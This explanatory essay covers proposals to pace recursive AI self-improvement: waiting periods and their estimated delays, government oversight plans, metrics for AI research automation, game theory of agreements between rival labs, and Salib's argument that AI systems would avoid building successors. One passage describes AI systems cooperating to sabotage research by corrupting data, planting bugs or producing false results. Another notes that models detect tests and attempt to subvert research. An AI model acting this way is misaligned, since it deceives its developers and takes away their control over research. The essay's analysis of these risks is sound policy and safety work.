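Amodei compares the wait before using a new model to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. This fits Yudkowsky's account of the Chicago reactor, where delayed neutrons kept the chain reaction slow enough to manage. But a company keeps doing research with its previous model while it waits. Suppose the previous model makes research 2.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model would make it three times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does as much research as it would in 54 days with the new model, so it loses only six days.

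The loss recurs with each new model, and every later model also arrives later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated this with the AI Futures Project's model and compared the result with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland used modelling from the same project:

| Rule | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
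| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait throughout | About 2 and 4 weeks to the same two milestones (Lifland) |
| One large training run delayed by 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |

The last row suggests that delaying a single scale-up achieves very little while research continues. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other rows apply a wait to every new model. Lifland also thinks the last row's figure is slightly too low. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

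Critics consider a 14-day wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop, not just slow down. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the waits for six generations of models would add only 84 days in total.

I think the wait would be more useful for testing than for delay. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, and METR's review of Anthropic's July models appeared almost four months later. Outside testers could do much more in 60 to 90 days if they had access from the start. Anthropic's rule covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so safety researchers can use the new model immediately while capabilities researchers must keep using the old one.

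The rule's wording has obvious loopholes. A company could release many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also claim that general work on its code isn't capabilities research. In the estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every increment.

Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about pausing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

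### Asking governments to set the pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their request is easier to accept than a ban because it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down yet. That would also leave the hardest decisions for later, including what speed is too fast and who can order a company to slow down.

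International agreement would be difficult even with good tools. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. Some researchers also doubt the companies' motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that an earlier call from Anthropic came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. That timing is a reason to check the company's claims, but it doesn't make a speed limit a bad idea.

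California has gone further than the letter. Recommendations released in November would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The report describes this self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input. If the law used that definition, a company could avoid the cap by keeping one person in the process, even though progress can accelerate long before the process is fully automated.

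A federal law might replace such state rules. In June, a frontier AI developer proposed writing the main state laws into federal law and then overriding the states, which would give developers a single set of rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plan would also have a federal centre measure recursive self-improvement. The centre would need figures that companies now keep secret.

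### Measuring how much research AI does

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics that could supply some of those figures. They are especially interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by giving people more time and better tools for checking.

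Five of the metrics show what such a system could reveal and where it could mislead:

| Metric | What a change might mean | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | A rapid fall may mean AI is finding better methods | Training aimed at the test |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on review may mean weaker supervision | Faster review tools |
| Compute's share of research spending | A rise may mean AI is replacing staff | More expensive chips |
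| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | A rise means more supervision is needed | Better detection |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | A longer list suggests more automation | Old practices finally written down |

For instance, a company that spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff has a compute share of 75%. If chip prices double and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86% without any automation.

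Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contains more defects, that is much more worrying than either change alone. They also suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. These would protect trade secrets but could hide one company moving much faster than the rest.

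The metrics don't limit anything by themselves, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. But without measurements like these, a speed limit would depend almost entirely on trusting what companies say.

### When rivals would keep an agreement

Companies often say that holding back is pointless because a rival will go ahead anyway. Whether this is true depends on how large the risk is and whether a second self-improvement loop adds to it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a simple game to examine this in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026).

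Two players each decide whether to start a recursive self-improvement loop. A player who starts one gains a benefit of 1. A single loop causes expected damage r, which both players suffer. If both players start loops, the expected damage doubles in one version of the game. In the other version it stays at r, perhaps because such loops are either always disastrous or always safe and nobody knows which.

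The table gives one player's payoffs. The other player's are the mirror image.

| Player | Rival | Risks add | With r = 3/4 | Risks don't add | With r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Starts | 1 − 2r | −1/2 | 1 − r | −1/2 |
| Starts | Holds off | 1 − r | 1/4 | 1 − r | −1/2 |
| Holds off | Starts | −r | −3/4 | −r | −3/2 |
| Holds off | Holds off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the risks add and r is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by 1/4 if it starts, whatever the rival does, but if both start, each gets −1/2 instead of the 0 it would get if both held off. A promise to hold off isn't enough, because each player gains 1/4 by breaking it, so the expected penalty for cheating has to exceed 1/4. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be more than 1/2. If they catch only one in ten, as might happen with a loop hidden inside a company, it must be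 more than 2.5, which is two and a half times the whole benefit of the loop.

If the risks don't add and r is 3/2, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each player does best by doing what it expects the rival to do. Starting while the rival holds off would lower a player's payoff from 0 to −1/2, but if the rival starts, the damage will happen anyway, so the player should start too. An agreement can therefore hold without penalties if each side trusts the other to hold off.

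How much trust this takes can be calculated. Let q be the chance that the rival starts. Starting gives −1/2 either way, while holding off gives −3/2 × q, so holding off is better if q is below one third. For any r above 1, the condition is

q < 1 − 1/r

With r = 10, a player should hold off even if the rival has an 89% chance of starting. Greater danger makes an agreement easier to keep in this game, as long as both players recognise it. A rival who believes that r is only 1/4 will start regardless, so sharing evidence about the risk may help an agreement as much as inspections.

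Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two versions. If the second loop adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. Above 2, holding off is better whatever the rival does. If the risks add in full, holding off is better whenever r is above 1, so a company that considers the risk that high should stop even without an agreement.

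Conitzer illustrates the Stag Hunt with two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Each lights candles because the other does, although neither would if living there alone. They may have started with tiny candles and kept the habit when only large ones were available. Similarly, AI companies could continue into recursive self-improvement because everyone has always pushed ahead.

Unlike the game, the real situation involves more than two companies, and they don't face one clear decision to start, though Conitzer points out that a well-defined red line could create one. The game also leaves out the harm a company may suffer from falling behind. If being the only one to hold off lowers a company's payoff by a further 1/2 in the Stag Hunt above, holding off is the better choice only if the rival's chance of starting is below one quarter, instead of one third.

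### Whether AI would hold itself back

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI system would have its own reasons to avoid building a better one. The standard argument for AI risk is that a more capable system may pursue different aims from its creator's and have reason to get its creator out of the way. Salib applies this to AI creators as well as human ones. (Words like "fear" are shorthand here for how a goal-directed system would act.)

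Giving the successor the same training target wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer rewards an AI system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal because that is how it earned the reward. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The first system has then failed to pass on its aim of bending metal. It can't simply copy its learned aims into the successor, because they are spread across billions of parameters.

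The system's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own aims.

| Order | Expected behaviour | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
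| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do all three | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks recognising the risk is easiest and solving alignment is hardest, which makes the third row the most likely. Most people can understand the danger of a more capable machine, few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People could use this time to solve alignment first.

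If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, AI systems wouldn't pause, but Salib argues that people would then probably solve alignment soon too. However, a system that can align a successor with its own aims isn't necessarily aligned with people's aims, so much would depend on whether people or AI systems solved the problem first.

Many improvements also pose little threat to a system's aims, such as running on faster chips, gathering better information or making temporary copies of itself that it later deletes. Salib replies that copies with self-centred aims would compete with one another and that large increases in speed might change a system's behaviour. Even so, these improvements could probably make a system far more capable before it had to risk creating a successor with different aims. A system that expects its developer to replace it anyway might also prefer a successor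 that roughly shares its aims.

Evidence since 2024 tends to go against Salib's prediction. Claude models write most of the code that Anthropic uses to build their successors, and progress has sped up. People can organise self-improvement without the consent of the system being improved. Salib did warn that they might push AI past human ability themselves, or improve it using systems with no awareness of their own aims. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code without any sign of weighing what a successor might want.

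Salib suggests that several AI systems could still cooperate to stop dangerous research, for example by inspecting one another's code to confirm their intentions. They might corrupt researchers' data, plant bugs or produce false results that lead to dead ends. This sabotage might slow the research, but Chan and colleagues want companies to count it as subversion. A developer that relied on such sabotage would have to accept that it had already lost control of its research.

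### Leaving alignment research to AI

A more popular hope is that AI will do the alignment research. If capabilities research speeds up tenfold because AI does the work, safety research might speed up tenfold too. Lifland is unconvinced, and doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence in the next year or two, even with AI's help.

Chan and colleagues suggest that safety research may speed up less than capabilities research, partly because its results are harder to check. Testing for hidden aims is much harder than testing for a gain in training speed.

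Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose each AI generation has a 1% chance of passing on a serious flaw that nobody notices. The chance of avoiding such a flaw is about 90% over ten generations and 61% over 50. Better safety methods might lower the error rate over time, while a flaw in the automated researcher could raise it.

Conitzer objects that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people hand over the work and stop supervising it, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work they do, and the outcome depends on whether they got that system right. Conitzer thinks an automated alignment process is better than nothing if self-improvement is going ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary."

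People may not even know which problem to give it. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to stopping AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants had very different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, some imagined AI that controls factories and robots, and others imagined AI that thinks in ways people can't follow at all.

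In the last case, even a well-meaning AI couldn't get useful guidance from people. Conitzer compares people in that position to a dog that can express a view about dinner but not about whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Partial automation looks much more promising. AI can search other models for failures that people then confirm, as Clune suggests, and it can review far more code and experiments than people have time to read. Neither task requires people to trust AI's judgement that a new model is safe. Anthropic's 14-day rule would let safety researchers use the new model for both tasks before it starts work on its successor.
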